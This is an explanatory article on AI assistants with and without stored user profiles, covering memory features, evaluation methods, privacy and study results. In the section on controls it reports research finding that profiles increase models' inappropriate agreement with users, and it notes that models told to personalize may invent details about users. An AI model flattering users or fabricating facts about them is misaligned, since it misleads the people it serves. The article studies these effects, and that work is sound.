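# Personal assistants with and without a user profile: effects on helpfulness and privacy

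## What is a user profile, and how does it reach the assistant?

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude is a program built around a large language model, which takes in text and continues it one small piece at a time. Before the model answers a request, the software around it can supply facts about the user. Each of these facts, such as an age, an occupation, an illness or a taste in food, is called a user attribute. A user profile is a set of user attributes included in the text that the model reads before it answers. An answer is profile-aware if that text includes the profile, and profile-free if the model answers the same request without it.

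Profiles have no standard form. In *Exploring the Potential of LLMs as Personalized Assistants*, Mok, Kim and colleagues (2025) built a test set called HiCUPID with 1,500 invented users. Each user has an age, a gender, a personality, an occupation and an income range, plus 25 preferences, opinions or experiences (such as liking soccer) and ten diary entries. Mok and colleagues use "profile" only for the first five items, but in the wider sense used here, all forty can belong to it. Commercial products organize personal details differently. Google's Memory summary, a settings page in Gemini, sorts them into background, relationships, work, interests and preferences, according to Keverenge (2026) in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary*.

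### What the model reads before it answers

The application always sends the user's message to the model as part of a longer text, the prompt. The prompt usually begins with the system prompt, which contains instructions from the company or developer that set the assistant's role, tone and limits and list any tools it can use. Most users never see it. Earlier messages from the conversation and any files or search results follow, and the new request comes last. Hidden markers separate the parts so that the model can tell a developer's instructions from a user's words.

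Applications commonly put profile fields in the system prompt or just after it. They can also attach the fields to the newest message or let the model fetch them partway through its work. In each case, the fields are ordinary text. Unless the developer adds an instruction about when to use them, the model has to decide whether, for example, a line about the user's health is relevant to the question.

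In symbols, let s be the system prompt, u the profile, h the conversation so far and x the new request. Let θ be the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training sets. The model draws its answer y from a probability distribution:

p(y | s, u, h, x; θ)

The profile-free answer comes from p(y | s, h, x; θ). Only u has gone, and the parameters are the same in both.

This is also how an assistant appears to remember. Loomba and Leong (2026) point out in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, an explainer from the law firm ZwillGen, that even within a single conversation the application typically resends the history, or a summary of it, with every message. For profiles, memory means notes or past conversations that an assistant stores and later puts back into its prompt.

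### One user and three requests

Take an invented user who is 58 years old, has type 1 diabetes and lives on a tight budget. The user has no name here, since a name would hint at sex and perhaps at ethnicity, and those would be two further attributes. On one day this user asks for a dinner plan, an explanation of a company's balance sheet, and an email to a hotel about an upcoming stay. A profile-aware prompt for the dinner might read:

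```
You are a general-purpose assistant. Answer clearly and briefly.

About the user:
  Age: 58
  Health: type 1 diabetes
  Budget: tight

Request: Plan a dinner for tonight.
```

Its profile-free twin is the same text with four lines missing:

```
You are a general-purpose assistant. Answer clearly and briefly.

Request: Plan a dinner for tonight.
```

Some products offer something close to the same assistant without a profile. Google said in March 2026 that Gemini users could switch personalization off for one chat, or choose "Try without personalization" to get a second version of an answer.

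An assistant without a profile can still receive personal information from the user's messages. For example, the user can type "plan a cheap dinner for someone with type 1 diabetes", which supplies two of the three attributes for that conversation and leaves out the third. A stored profile saves the user that typing, but it also supplies the same facts when nobody asked for them.

The three fields are worth quite different amounts across the three requests. The table gives plausible effects, reasoned from the requests themselves.

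| Request | Age: 58 | Type 1 diabetes | Tight budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan dinner | Little help; may bring in assumptions about what older people eat | Real help with carbohydrates; a wrong figure could do harm | Real help with ingredients; may narrow the menu too far |
| Explain a balance sheet | No help; may make the tone condescending | No help; may produce a strained medical analogy | No help; may turn the answer towards household finances |
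| Email a hotel | Useful only for asking about an age-related discount | Useful if the user wants a fridge for insulin; otherwise discloses an illness | Useful for asking about cheaper rates; may disclose money trouble |

The profile can help most with dinner, but a mistake there could also hurt the user. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, and many match each dose to the carbohydrate in the meal. Listing the grams of carbohydrate per portion would save this user some work, but if the figure is wrong, the dose may be wrong too. Leaving out bread and pasta is not a safe default either, because someone who then injects the usual dose can end up with dangerously low blood sugar.

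For the balance sheet, it would help the assistant to know how much accounting the user already knows, but the profile doesn't include this. Most people would be content for the assistant to know about their diabetes while it plans dinner, but many would not want it mentioned in the email, which the hotel will read. A fixed profile puts the line about diabetes into both the dinner prompt and the email prompt.

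### How attributes get into the prompt

The user may have typed those three lines into a form. ChatGPT has custom instructions, which OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* defines as direct guidance from the user about what the assistant should know and how it should respond. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* describes a similar settings page, where the user clicks "Add", types a fact and submits it. Attributes entered this way are stated attributes, meaning that the user gave them in their own words and can usually recall doing so.

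With saved memory, the assistant writes at least part of the user profile. ChatGPT's saved memories include details that the user asked it to keep and others that the system saved as useful context. OpenAI stores them separately from chats, so deleting a chat does not necessarily delete the memories saved from it. The older version of ChatGPT's memory keeps an explicit list of items, while the newer one continually updates a broader summary. Anthropic has moved in the opposite direction with Claude, from a summary to separate notes. Claude's previous system summarized past conversations and refreshed the summary every 24 hours. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes notes that Claude saves by topic during a chat. A list is easier to check line by line, but a running summary can reflect a change in circumstances without the user having to find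 the old entry. The summary's wording can also drift with each rewrite.

A third route stores the conversations themselves and searches them when a request comes in. A common method uses embeddings, lists of numbers that a model computes from passages of text so that passages on related subjects get similar lists. The application computes embeddings for the stored passages and the new request, then copies the few passages most similar to the request into the prompt. Engineers call the general technique retrieval-augmented generation, and Anthropic uses it for Claude's search of past chats. Loomba and Leong give the example of a request for dinner recommendations that retrieves an earlier note about a gluten allergy, though the request doesn't mention the allergy. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* describes a user who once mentioned liking Thai food and later asks what to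 have for lunch.

With retrieval, the profile changes with the request. If M is the store of past material and R is the search procedure, the profile for request x is u = R(x, M). Ideally, the dinner request retrieves the note about the user's diabetes, and the balance sheet request retrieves nothing. But the search can miss a relevant note or return one that only shares vocabulary with the request. For example, a question about a company's "liquidity" could retrieve notes about the user's own money worries.

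Connected apps can give an assistant much more information than the user has told it. Google's *About personalization with Connected Apps* lists Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Photos, YouTube, Search, Maps and Wallet, among others, as services that eligible users can link to Gemini. Google warns there that the data may touch on race, religion and health. ChatGPT can also draw on connected apps such as Gmail, depending on plan and region. Location data requires no connected app. Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Gemini always collects it, by default as a general area from the IP address or the home and work addresses in the user's Google Account.

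Finally, the system can infer an attribute that nobody stated. This can happen on any route where software writes the profile. Depending on the user's settings, Google uses Photos data to infer interests, relationships to the people pictured and places visited, partly by associating the user's face with locations and times. In HiCUPID, the conversations hint at each attribute, and the assistant has to infer it. Mok and colleagues justify this design by arguing that personal information changes over time, so supplying it explicitly is often infeasible.

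Systems can draw false inferences about a user from ordinary events. Loomba and Leong imagine a user with a gluten allergy who asks for a bakery for a friend who loves sponge cake, and a system that then concludes the user no longer has the allergy. A pharmacy receipt for insulin in a connected mailbox would support a correct inference of diabetes for the invented user, but a false one for someone who collects a husband's prescriptions. In either case, the prompt could contain the line "Health: type 1 diabetes", identical to what a user would have typed. The model can't treat a guess more cautiously than a user's own statement unless the application also records where the attribute came from.

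### A profile in the prompt is different from training

Loomba and Leong write that when an assistant knows its user, the information is almost always in notes that the application stores separately from the model. Learning about the user does not change the model's parameters in these cases.

Developers can also train the model further on examples of what one person likes, which gives parameters θ′ that lean towards that person's taste with no profile in the prompt. Often they train only a small add-on to the model, because a full copy for every user would be very expensive. Mok and colleagues test four methods that work when the model answers and three that train it. If the invented user's finances improve, someone can quickly edit the budget line in a profile, and the next answer will reflect it. Nobody can edit a preference trained into the parameters this way, and the user cannot read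 it on a settings page.

Providers also use chats to train the model that all users share. For personal accounts, OpenAI may use both chats and remembered information for this when a setting called "Improve the model for everyone" is on. Google does not train generative models directly on a user's Gmail inbox or Photos library when those apps are connected to Gemini. If the user's activity setting allows, it does train on the summaries, excerpts and inferences that Gemini draws from them to answer a prompt, and Google acknowledges that the summary of a short email may be the email itself. This training does not give the shared model a profile of the user, but it can include an attribute that was added to a prompt to improve a dinner suggestion.

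### What the three assistants store by default

Claude has the clearest defaults. As of the end of August 2026, memory was on by default for individual accounts (the Free, Pro and Max plans) and off for organizations on Team and Enterprise plans. Search of past chats, which only paying users have, was also on by default. Claude does not save sensitive subjects such as health, race, religion, politics or gender identity to memory unless users allow it. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of remembering a gluten allergy when suggesting a week's recipes. Claude does not save government ID numbers, criminal history, financial account numbers or immigration status, whatever settings the user chooses.

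OpenAI's help page for ChatGPT, as of late October 2026, explains what happens when Memory is on but does not state whether it is on by default for personal accounts. When it is on, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, uploaded files and connected apps, depending on plan and region. OpenAI describes no default exclusion for health or similar subjects, and warns that sensitive information can appear in Memory if the user shares it. The newer form of memory is off by default in ChatGPT for Healthcare and in regulated Enterprise workspaces.

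Google is changing how Gemini saves chats and uses them for training. Google stated in July 2026 that a setting called Keep Activity was on by default for adults with personal accounts, and *Scope and opt-out of model training on Gemini personal account chats* (2026) confirmed this from Google's help pages on 8 November. Keep Activity saved chats for 18 months unless the user picked another period, and let Google train models on them. With the setting off, Google kept new chats for 72 hours. On 17 November, McNeal (2026) reported in *Google now lets Gemini users opt out of AI training* that Google was separating the two functions, so that users could keep a history and still refuse training. McNeal wrote that both are now off by default, and that chats held with history off stay on Google's servers for around two months. Google planned to introduce the change over the following weeks, and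 it is unclear whether it will affect accounts that already had Keep Activity on.

Gemini has a separate setting for using past chats to personalize its responses. Google described it as on by default when it brought the feature to Canada. 9to5Google (2026) reported in February that free users everywhere except Europe were also getting it. Users must opt in, however, to connect other Google apps. Personalization from past chats relies on saved chat history, so it would presumably have very little to use if an account really does start with history off.

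If the invented user mentions the diabetes in passing, in a personal account with default settings, the outcome depends on the product. Claude will not save it to memory, although a paying user can still ask Claude to search the old conversation. ChatGPT may save it if Memory is on. Gemini may use it if Memory is on and the chat is in the saved history. A week later, "Plan a dinner for tonight" could be answered with a profile in one app and without one in another, and the same would be true of the hotel email.

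## How is an assistant with a profile compared with one without?

Researchers test the effect of a user profile by giving a model the same request from the same user twice, once with the profile in the prompt and once without it, and comparing the answers. The invented user's two dinner prompts are one such pair. Comparing people who have memory switched on with people who have it off would be easier, but the two groups probably differ in other ways and ask for different things. If those with memory on were happier with their answers, the profile might not be the reason.

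### The effect of a profile

Suppose a researcher collects N requests, each from a user with a profile. For request i, let aᵢ be the profile-aware answer and bᵢ the profile-free answer, and let qᵢ measure how good an answer is for the user who made that request. The average effect of the profile is:

Δ = (1/N) × Σᵢ [qᵢ(aᵢ) − qᵢ(bᵢ)]

If Δ is positive, the profile helps on average. The subscript on q matters because the same answer, such as a recipe with carbohydrate figures, can be more useful to one person than to another. Using a single standard of quality for everyone would miss much of the benefit a profile is meant to provide.

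Models normally generate answers with some randomness, so even two answers to an identical prompt will differ. To reduce this effect, researchers can average the scores of several answers to each prompt or set the temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero.

In many experiments, a judge picks the better of the two answers instead of rating each on a scale. The result is a win rate, where 50% means no overall preference. Win rates are easy to collect, but they measure only how often an answer is better, not by how much. If a profile slightly improved nine answers about dinner and led to a dangerously wrong carbohydrate figure in one other, the assistant with the profile could still win 90% of the comparisons.

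Some experiments measure the effect of a profile without using a judge. *Less Is Personal* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) measures the probability the model assigns to a reference answer, which is either known to be correct or written by the user. The gain from a profile S is ℓ(S) − ℓ(∅), where ℓ(S) is the answer's average log-probability per token when the prompt contains S, and ∅ is the empty profile. This method works only when a reference answer exists, which rules out most of what people ask an assistant.

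Researchers can also train two models, one on examples with profiles and one on the same examples without them. *MedGuardBench* (2026) did this with models that flag medically unsafe cases for a particular patient. The models without profiles still caught most unsafe cases, but only because they flagged cases indiscriminately, including many safe ones. Part of the gap between the two kinds of model may come from the training, because the profile-free models learned from explanations that mentioned patient details they could not see. *MedGuardBench* acknowledges that better-suited explanations could have narrowed it. Testing one trained model with and without a profile in its prompt avoids this problem.

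### What the controls rule out

A profile does more than inform the model. It also lengthens the prompt, and any text about a person might make the answer chattier or more deferential, whoever the person is. Researchers therefore add a mismatched profile, which belongs to somebody else or has scrambled contents. The total effect then splits in two:

matched − none = (mismatched − none) + (matched − mismatched)

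"Mismatched − none" is the effect of having a profile in the prompt at all, and "matched − mismatched" is the effect of having the right profile rather than a wrong one.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used this control to study how often models agree with a user when they should object. They sent 14 models 3,298 messages, each written for a particular invented user and designed to draw the model's agreement. Placing that user's profile directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. Another person's profile barely changed the rate, so nearly all of the effect depended on the profile fitting the message.

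The comparison depends on whose profile is used as the mismatch. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose someone as different as possible from the user in age, gender, occupation, politics and race or ethnicity. This is a demanding test, but a very different profile can itself make the answer worse. If the dinner prompt described a 22-year-old athlete with no illness, the answer could easily be worse than one written with no profile, and the real profile would look good by comparison. To detect this, an experiment needs a prompt with no profile as well as the mismatched one.

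Liu and colleagues use a finer version for past records. A user's old review, with the star rating the user gave, may help a model predict the next rating simply because it shows what a good answer looks like. Anyone's review could do that. So they take one record d out of the profile and put in a record d′ from another user, matched on task, subject, relevance to the request, length and, where available, date. The personal value of d is how much it adds beyond what the replacements add on average:

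value(d) = [ℓ(S) − ℓ(S without d)]₊ − average over d′ of [ℓ(S with d′ in place of d) − ℓ(S without d)]₊

The small plus sign means that negative values count as zero. This value counts only if the whole profile beats the empty one. Otherwise, a harmful profile could get credit just because other people's records did even more harm.

#### The instruction to personalize

Many prompts contain an instruction along with facts about the user. The system prompt in *The Personalization Mirage* (2026), for example, also told the model to be "specific and personalized". Comparing that prompt with a bare one would test the facts and the instruction together. A control prompt can separate them by keeping the instruction and deleting every fact. If its answers still get higher ratings than the bare prompt's, the improvement comes from the instruction. The instruction may also lead a model to make up details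 about the user so that its answer is specific. One way to catch this is to have a judge extract every claim about the user from each answer and check it against the facts in the prompt, as *The Personalization Mirage* did.

#### One attribute at a time

Comparing answers with and without the whole profile doesn't show which line caused a difference. For the dinner request, a researcher could delete the line about diabetes, or replace it with "no known illness", and leave age and budget unchanged. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, similarly reversed a stated preference to see whether the answer would reverse too.

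*Beyond Preference Following* (2026) tests requests to rewrite a text, each in four versions. The first has no profile, the second includes only the preference relevant to the request, the third adds the user's other writing preferences, and the fourth adds personal details irrelevant to the task. The source text and grading criteria stay the same, so a drop in quality from one version to the next suggests that the added information caused it.

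#### Profile and memory together

A real prompt may hold both a profile and past conversations, and the two can contain the same facts. A factorial experiment tests every combination. Let P be 1 if the profile is present and 0 if not, and let M do the same for memory. The expected outcome is:

Y = β₀ + β₁P + β₂M + β₃PM

β₁ is the effect of the profile without memory, and β₂ is the effect of memory without the profile. β₃, the interaction, is the amount by which the two together differ from the sum of their separate effects. If memory already contains everything in the profile, adding the profile should change little, and β₃ will have the opposite sign to β₁.

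Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 13 conditions that varied both the profile and the kind of earlier conversation. Each conversation was about 32,000 tokens long (tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes). The table shows the change in the rate of inappropriate agreement, in percentage points, relative to a prompt with neither profile nor conversation.

| Conversation before the message | No profile | User's profile | Effect of the profile |
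|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +6.97 | +6.97 |
| Unrelated maths, science and coding | −1.45 | +2.42 | +3.87 |
| The user's own | about +1.7 | +3.53 | +1.82 |

A long technical conversation with nothing personal in it (middle row) cut the profile's effect by more than 40%, probably because it put so much text between the profile and the message. Only the further drop from 3.87 to 1.82 is good evidence that the user's own conversation made some of the profile redundant.

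#### Order and length

When a judge compares two answers, the one it reads first may have an advantage. The usual remedy is to run each comparison in both orders. Let p_ab be the probability that the judge picks answer a when a comes first, and p_ba the probability that it picks b when b comes first. The corrected score for a is (p_ab + 1 − p_ba)/2. If a judge picked the first answer 70% of the time regardless of content, the score would be (0.7 + 1 − 0.7)/2 = 0.5, which correctly shows no preference for either answer.

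Answer length can distort the comparison, because judges and users often favour longer answers and a profile can change how much the model writes. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that people picked answers from models with a profile in the prompt less often than generic answers, largely because the profile-aware answers were shorter.

The difference between the two assistants is worth reporting both with and without an adjustment for response length. The unadjusted difference is the one that matters to someone deciding whether to switch personalization on, because it includes any loss of content, such as when a profile leads the model to leave out half a recipe. The adjusted difference is more useful to a developer, who wants to know whether the content fits the user better at a given length.

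### Who decides which answer is better?

The natural judge of qᵢ is the user who made the request. But recruiting thousands of users is expensive, so many experiments use another language model as the judge, often with access to the profile.

These model judges have a mixed record of predicting individual people's preferences. Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, found that models judging on behalf of a described person agreed poorly and inconsistently with real people's choices. Agreement improved when the models could mark verdicts as uncertain and the researchers kept only the confident ones. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), researchers interviewed people about personalized research reports, then asked four newer model judges to predict what those people had liked. The judges did no better than a rule that always gives the most common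 answer. In PRISM-X, models playing the user recovered the overall ranking of four assistants but picked a given person's favourite only 32% to 40% of the time.

Some judge models are also biased toward answers that mention the user's profile. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) examined answers that explicitly mention a user attribute, with a phrase such as "Given your interest in machine learning", but don't adapt the content to it. Several open-weight judges gave higher scores to explicit mentions, while human annotators hardly cared. Models that made more of these mentions in their own answers also tended to reward them more as judges. An experiment with such a judge would show a benefit from profiles even if the user got nothing from them.

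*APM* (2026) removes the effect of a judge's bias towards particular traits of an answer. It invents users and randomly assigns which traits each of them likes, so that across many assignments every trait is wanted as often as it is unwanted. A judge that always favours formal answers then helps an assistant with half of the users and hurts it with the other half. *APM* proves that an assistant that ignores the user scores zero on average, however biased the judge is. The method doesn't work with real people, because an experimenter can't assign their tastes.

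Experimenters also have to decide whether to show the judge the profile. Without it, a judge may mistake a good low-carbohydrate dinner for an oddly restrictive one. It may also miss dangers. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) found that judges gave significantly different safety scores depending on whether they knew the user's circumstances, especially for highly vulnerable users. But a judge that sees the profile can start rewarding answers for mentioning it. The cautious choice is to run the experiment both ways.

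### Why privacy needs its own measure

If the email to the hotel mentions the user's diabetes unnecessarily, a judge might rate it higher for its detail, and the user might send it without noticing. The quality score would rise even though the user had lost some privacy. To combine quality and privacy into one score, a researcher would have to decide how to weigh a better email against a disclosed illness, and people would disagree widely about that.

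A profile can reduce a user's privacy without changing the answer. If the balance sheet explanation is word for word the same with and without the profile, Δ is zero for that request, but the application has still sent a line about the user's health to the model provider's servers.

Researchers can use the same pairs to measure a second outcome, such as how many private attributes a message reveals to someone who doesn't need them. If the request doesn't mention an attribute, the assistant without a profile can reveal it only by guessing, so almost all such disclosures come from the profile. *Puda* (2026) scored personalization and privacy risk separately at several levels of data sharing. Settings with lower privacy risk tended to produce less personalized answers, a trade-off that a single combined score would have hidden. A model judge scored personalization, and its scores correlated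 only moderately with those of eight human raters (about 0.45 to 0.53).

### An experiment with 1,000 real requests

*UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) combines many of these controls in one experiment. It uses 1,000 requests from the logs of a widely used AI assistant in China, whose users had opted in to research. The requests cover 12 kinds of task, including office writing, homework, health questions, personal finance and companionship, and 63.2% of them came partway through a conversation. Each request comes with a profile of the user who made it.

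The profile has seven facets, which the researchers derived from platform records. The last column of the table shows roughly what the invented user from the dinner example would get.

| Facet | Evidence | The invented user |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback habit | Reactions to answers over 30 days | Depends on past clicks |
| Age | Age range on the account | 51 or older |
| Spending power | Mainly the price tier of the phone | Low, if the phone is cheap |
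| Use of AI | Number of prompts; rival AI apps installed | Depends on use |
| Role in life | Age, student and parent flags | Retired or senior, from age alone |
| Region | City of residence | Depends on address |
| Schooling | Education signals on the platform | Depends on records |

A program turns the seven values into a persona card, a short description of a person. For example, a card might describe a well-educated working adult in a big city who owns an expensive phone, uses AI often and tends to dislike answers.

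Hong and colleagues tested seven assistants: Qwen3.7-Max, DeepSeek-v4-pro, Hunyuan-3, GLM-5.2, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each assistant answered every request with the card in the prompt and again without it. The prompts differed only in the card. The temperature was zero, and tools and extended reasoning were switched off.

They then compared the answers using a judge model built on Hunyuan-3. They trained it on cases in which a user had asked the assistant to regenerate an answer, assuming that the user preferred the later one. They varied whether the judge saw the card independently of whether the assistant had seen it. In a pilot, reversing the order of two answers changed the verdict in 9.3% of comparisons, so they judged each pair in both orders and averaged the results, as described above.

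The judge's knowledge of the user made a considerable difference:

| What the judge knew about the user | Chose the profile-free answer | Chose the profile-aware answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| A scrambled profile | about 59% | about 41% |
| The user's own profile | 54.8% | 45.2% |

The answers are the same in every row. When the judge could see the user's profile, support for the profile-free answer fell by 7.7 percentage points. With a scrambled profile, 57% of that shift disappeared, and the middle row is calculated from this figure. Hong and colleagues conclude that the shift comes from matching the profile to the user, not from the mere presence of profile text. That is true of the larger part of the shift, but the other 43%, about 3.3 points, remained even when the profile was wrong. Some of what looks like informed judgment is therefore the judge favoring personalized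 answers whenever it sees a profile.

Even when the judge had the right profile, it picked the profile-free answer slightly more often. If the experiment had used only a judge without the profile, the results would have shown a clear preference for the profile-free answer.

### Which users and requests gained?

The average conceals large differences between users, and the widest split was by feedback habit.

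| Feedback habit | Definition | Profile-aware answer chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Expressive | At least five reactions, 20% to 70% of them positive | 62.8% |
| Critical | At least two negative reactions, under 20% positive | 61.3% |
| Lenient | At least two positive reactions, over 70% positive | 43.9% |
| Silent | Reacts to fewer than 1% of prompts, or never | 39.5% |
| Light | Occasional reactions that fit no other group | 38.1% |

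Silent and light users make up 65.6% of the sample, so they largely determine the overall figure of 45.2%. When Hong and colleagues weighted every group equally, the figure rose to 49.9%, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. (The plain average of the five rates in the table is 49.1%, so their calculation must have been slightly different.) A company that wants to know how a change would affect its typical user should weight groups by size, at least if its users resemble the sample. Equal weights are more useful for studying whether profiles work for different kinds of people, including rare ones.

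The verdicts in the table come from the judge model, not from critical or silent users themselves. The judge had just read a card describing the user, for instance as prone to dislike answers. People who rarely react to answers presumably also left fewer of the choices used to train the judge, so its guesses about them could well be worse. Consistent with this, a genuine match between profile and user explained 66% of the effect for expressive users but only 34% for silent ones.

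Results varied with the subject of the request, but less than they varied between users. Profile-aware answers did best in current affairs (50.9%) and travel (49.1%), and worst in law (37.8%), shopping (37.9%) and computing (39.1%). The shopping result is surprising because knowing a user's budget should help, although the price of someone's phone is a weak guide to what they want to spend on a kettle.

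The judge chose the profile-aware answer less often as conversations grew longer. It did so 50.2% of the time with no earlier dialogue, 42.7% after one earlier turn, and 39.6% after four or more. This may be because the conversation has already shown what the user wants. But the conversations were not assigned at random, so the difference could also arise because people bring different problems to a long conversation than to an opening message. The experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues is stronger on this point because it placed the same message after different conversations. It also found a weaker profile effect, though for inappropriate agreement and not for overall quality.

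#### Shorter answers

Six of the seven assistants wrote shorter answers when they had a profile. The more an assistant shortened its answers, the less often the judge chose its profile-aware versions, with a correlation of 0.96. GPT-5.5 did not shorten its answers, and it was the only assistant whose profile-aware answers won in all five feedback groups, with win rates from 57.1% among light users to 72.0% among critical ones. Every other assistant's profile-aware answers lost in at least three groups.

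This could mean that most of the harm comes from the loss of content and little from the profile itself. However, the correlation is based on only seven assistants, and GPT-5.5 may differ from the others in more than answer length. A direct test would repeat the comparison with each assistant asked to keep its answers as long with a profile as without one.

Being good at using profiles also did not mean that a model gave better answers overall. GPT-5.5, for example, came sixth of seven in the overall ranking of answers. A general leaderboard could therefore mislead a company choosing a model for a personalized product.

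### How well does the judge match real choices?

These results all depend on the judge, so Hong and colleagues compared its judgments with users' preferences. Their second benchmark, URM-Bench, contains 800 pairs of answers, with the user's preference in each pair taken from the logs. In some pairs, the assistant offered two answers and the user picked one. Others come from regenerated answers. The pairs are divided into four groups of 200 according to why the preferred answer was better.

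The researchers tested 19 judges, their own and 18 general-purpose models, with and without the persona card. Guessing would score 50%.

| Why the preferred answer was better | Average change with a profile, 19 judges | Their own judge, without and with a profile | Human annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| It recognized the user's present state | −0.7 points | 86.5% and 86.5% | 87.0% |
| It inferred an underlying need | −1.9 points | 80.5% and 80.5% | 80.2% |
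| It suited the user's preferred style | +10.7 points | 62.0% and 76.0% | 80.7% |
| It respected a long-term preference | +1.7 points | 78.5% and 84.5% | 82.9% |

Profiles helped all 19 judges on style. Only six improved on need, where the average fell slightly. This makes sense because the card covers schooling and experience with AI, which give some indication of how technical or detailed an answer should be, but not of what the person is trying to get done. A card with the line "type 1 diabetes" might help a great deal with need, but URM-Bench doesn't test this because none of its cards has such a line.

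The profile raised the overall accuracy of the researchers' own judge from 76.9% to 81.9%, close to the 82.7% average of ten human annotators. The general-purpose models scored much lower, between 55.1% and 65.3% without a profile. Letting four of them reason for longer did not reliably improve accuracy, and in the test without a profile it lowered GPT-5.5's accuracy by 5.1 points. The annotators, who had no profiles, matched the users' choices on style more often than the best judge did with one. People can apparently pick up some of the information in a profile from the conversation.

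The comparison is a little unfair to the general-purpose models, because the home judge was trained on regenerated answers and the test includes more of them. The label may also be unreliable, since a user who asks for a new answer was presumably unhappy with the old one, but the new one was not necessarily better.

The training format made a larger difference than the profile. *UXBench* (2026), the team's earlier benchmark, used a judge trained on about 17,000 answers that users had individually liked or disliked, and this judge predicted such feedback well. On URM-Bench, a judge trained on single likes and dislikes scored 52.8%, barely above chance. Training a model to compare two answers directly brought the score to 76.9%. Learning to predict whether someone will click "like" seems to be poor preparation for predicting which of two answers that person would choose.

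Hong and colleagues also checked that their judge was using the card. A placebo card with no information changed accuracy by 0.1 points, while reversing all seven facets changed it by 7.3 points overall and by 17.4 points on style. Changing only the user's expertise moved the style score by 11 points, but changing the region had almost no effect. A stricter test of whether the judge drew the right conclusion from technical proficiency found no significant effect. The card's content therefore clearly affects the judge's scores, but it is less clear that the judge always interprets it correctly.

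The researchers also evaluated the assistants with a model that plays the user. It continues the conversation, rates it from the user's side and can leave. They showed it examples of what real users had written in similar situations. This made the language more realistic for most of the models they tried, but did not consistently make the feedback behaviour more lifelike. The simulated user ranked the assistants much as the judge did, but because of this limitation, their agreement is weaker support than it seems.

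### How far do the results reach?

Hong and colleagues wanted difficult cases, so they drew their requests from 71,221 sessions in which a user had given explicit negative feedback. The requests are therefore not a sample of everyday use. The researchers removed sessions involving self-harm, politics and several other sensitive subjects, and used models to discard complaints that seemed to be the fault of the request. Of the remaining failures, 34.7% involve wordiness or poor formatting, and 6.8% involve factual errors. Profiles might do better or worse on the many requests that assistants already handle well, and the experiment did not test how they affect conversations about suicide.

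The profiles are a bigger limitation. Platform records let the researchers study many users without giving them a questionnaire, but the records are crude. The platform's label for a user's wealth disagreed with the price of the user's phone in about a fifth of cases. Anyone aged 51 or over counts as retired or senior unless another flag takes priority, so the invented 58-year-old would be put in that group even if they still worked. The card would contain nothing about diabetes or food, and the tight budget would appear only if the user owned a cheap phone. A near-even result for cards like this one is weak evidence about profiles in which users state what they need, and Hong and colleagues themselves call for profiles built around goals, knowledge and preferences.

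Many of the researchers work at Tencent, which makes Hunyuan-3. The judge is based on Hunyuan-3, which is also one of the seven assistants tested, and a judge may favour writing that resembles its own. Any such bias should mostly cancel in the comparison of answers with and without a profile, because both answers come from the same assistant. It could still affect the ranking of the assistants against each other, in which Hunyuan-3 came third, behind Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-v4-pro.

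## Do people find the assistant more helpful when it has their profile?

In the largest experiments where people judged answers written for them, including a profile in the prompt did not make the assistant more helpful. Hong and colleagues also got a nearly even split when they used a model as the judge. People did notice a benefit when the answer depended on a fact about them, such as how much they knew about the subject.

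### Four models, compared blind

In 2023, 1,500 people described themselves, wrote a few sentences about how they wanted an AI to behave, and rated answers from various language models. Two years later, 530 of them returned for PRISM-X, a follow-up study by Kirk and colleagues. The returning participants were born in 52 countries and lived in 32.

Each participant talked to four models without knowing which was which. The generic model was an off-the-shelf version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model. The second had the participant's profile in its prompt. Kirk and colleagues had trained the other two on the ratings from 2023. One learned from everyone's pooled ratings. The other also learned ten vectors (lists of numbers) for each person to represent that person's tastes.

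Participants completed four rounds: one on any subject, one on their values, one on something controversial and one on emotional wellbeing. In each round, they typed an opening message, saw all four models' answers and chose a favourite. They then talked to all four models for at least two minutes in total, ranked them, and rated each conversation from 0 to 100.

| Model | Chosen as best first answer | Rating compared with the generic model |
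|---|---|---|
| Generic | 22.0% | – |
| Profile in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.61 |
| Trained on pooled preferences | 28.5% | +4.33 |
| Trained on individual preferences | 31.8% | +5.78 |

The model with the profile came last on both measures. Its odds of being the favourite were 0.80 times those of the generic model, both after the first answer and after the whole conversation. In the final rankings, it beat the generic model about 43% of the time. In a hypothetical auction for a subscription, participants would also have paid 22 cents a week less for it.

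Participants didn't find the profile-prompted model more personal either. When they rated how likely each model was to know their preferences, they scored it 3.88 points below the generic model, which had no information about them. People seem to have trouble separating how personalized an answer is from how good it is. In 79.4% of trials, the first answer they called most personalized was also the one they liked best.

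The profile-prompted model's shorter answers account for much of its disadvantage. Its first answers averaged 262 characters, against 306 for the generic model, and each additional 100 characters multiplied an answer's odds of being chosen by 1.57. At that rate, being 44 characters shorter would multiply the odds by about 0.82, which is almost the whole observed effect. When Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the profile's disadvantage in choices and rankings was no longer statistically significant.

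#### Does a richer profile help?

The profile-prompted model came in four versions, and each participant got one at random. For half of the participants, the profile contained only demographic details, such as age, gender and employment status. For the others, GPT-4o added a summary of the person's stated preferences, past conversations and ratings. Separately, half got a model with 8 billion parameters and half got one with 70 billion.

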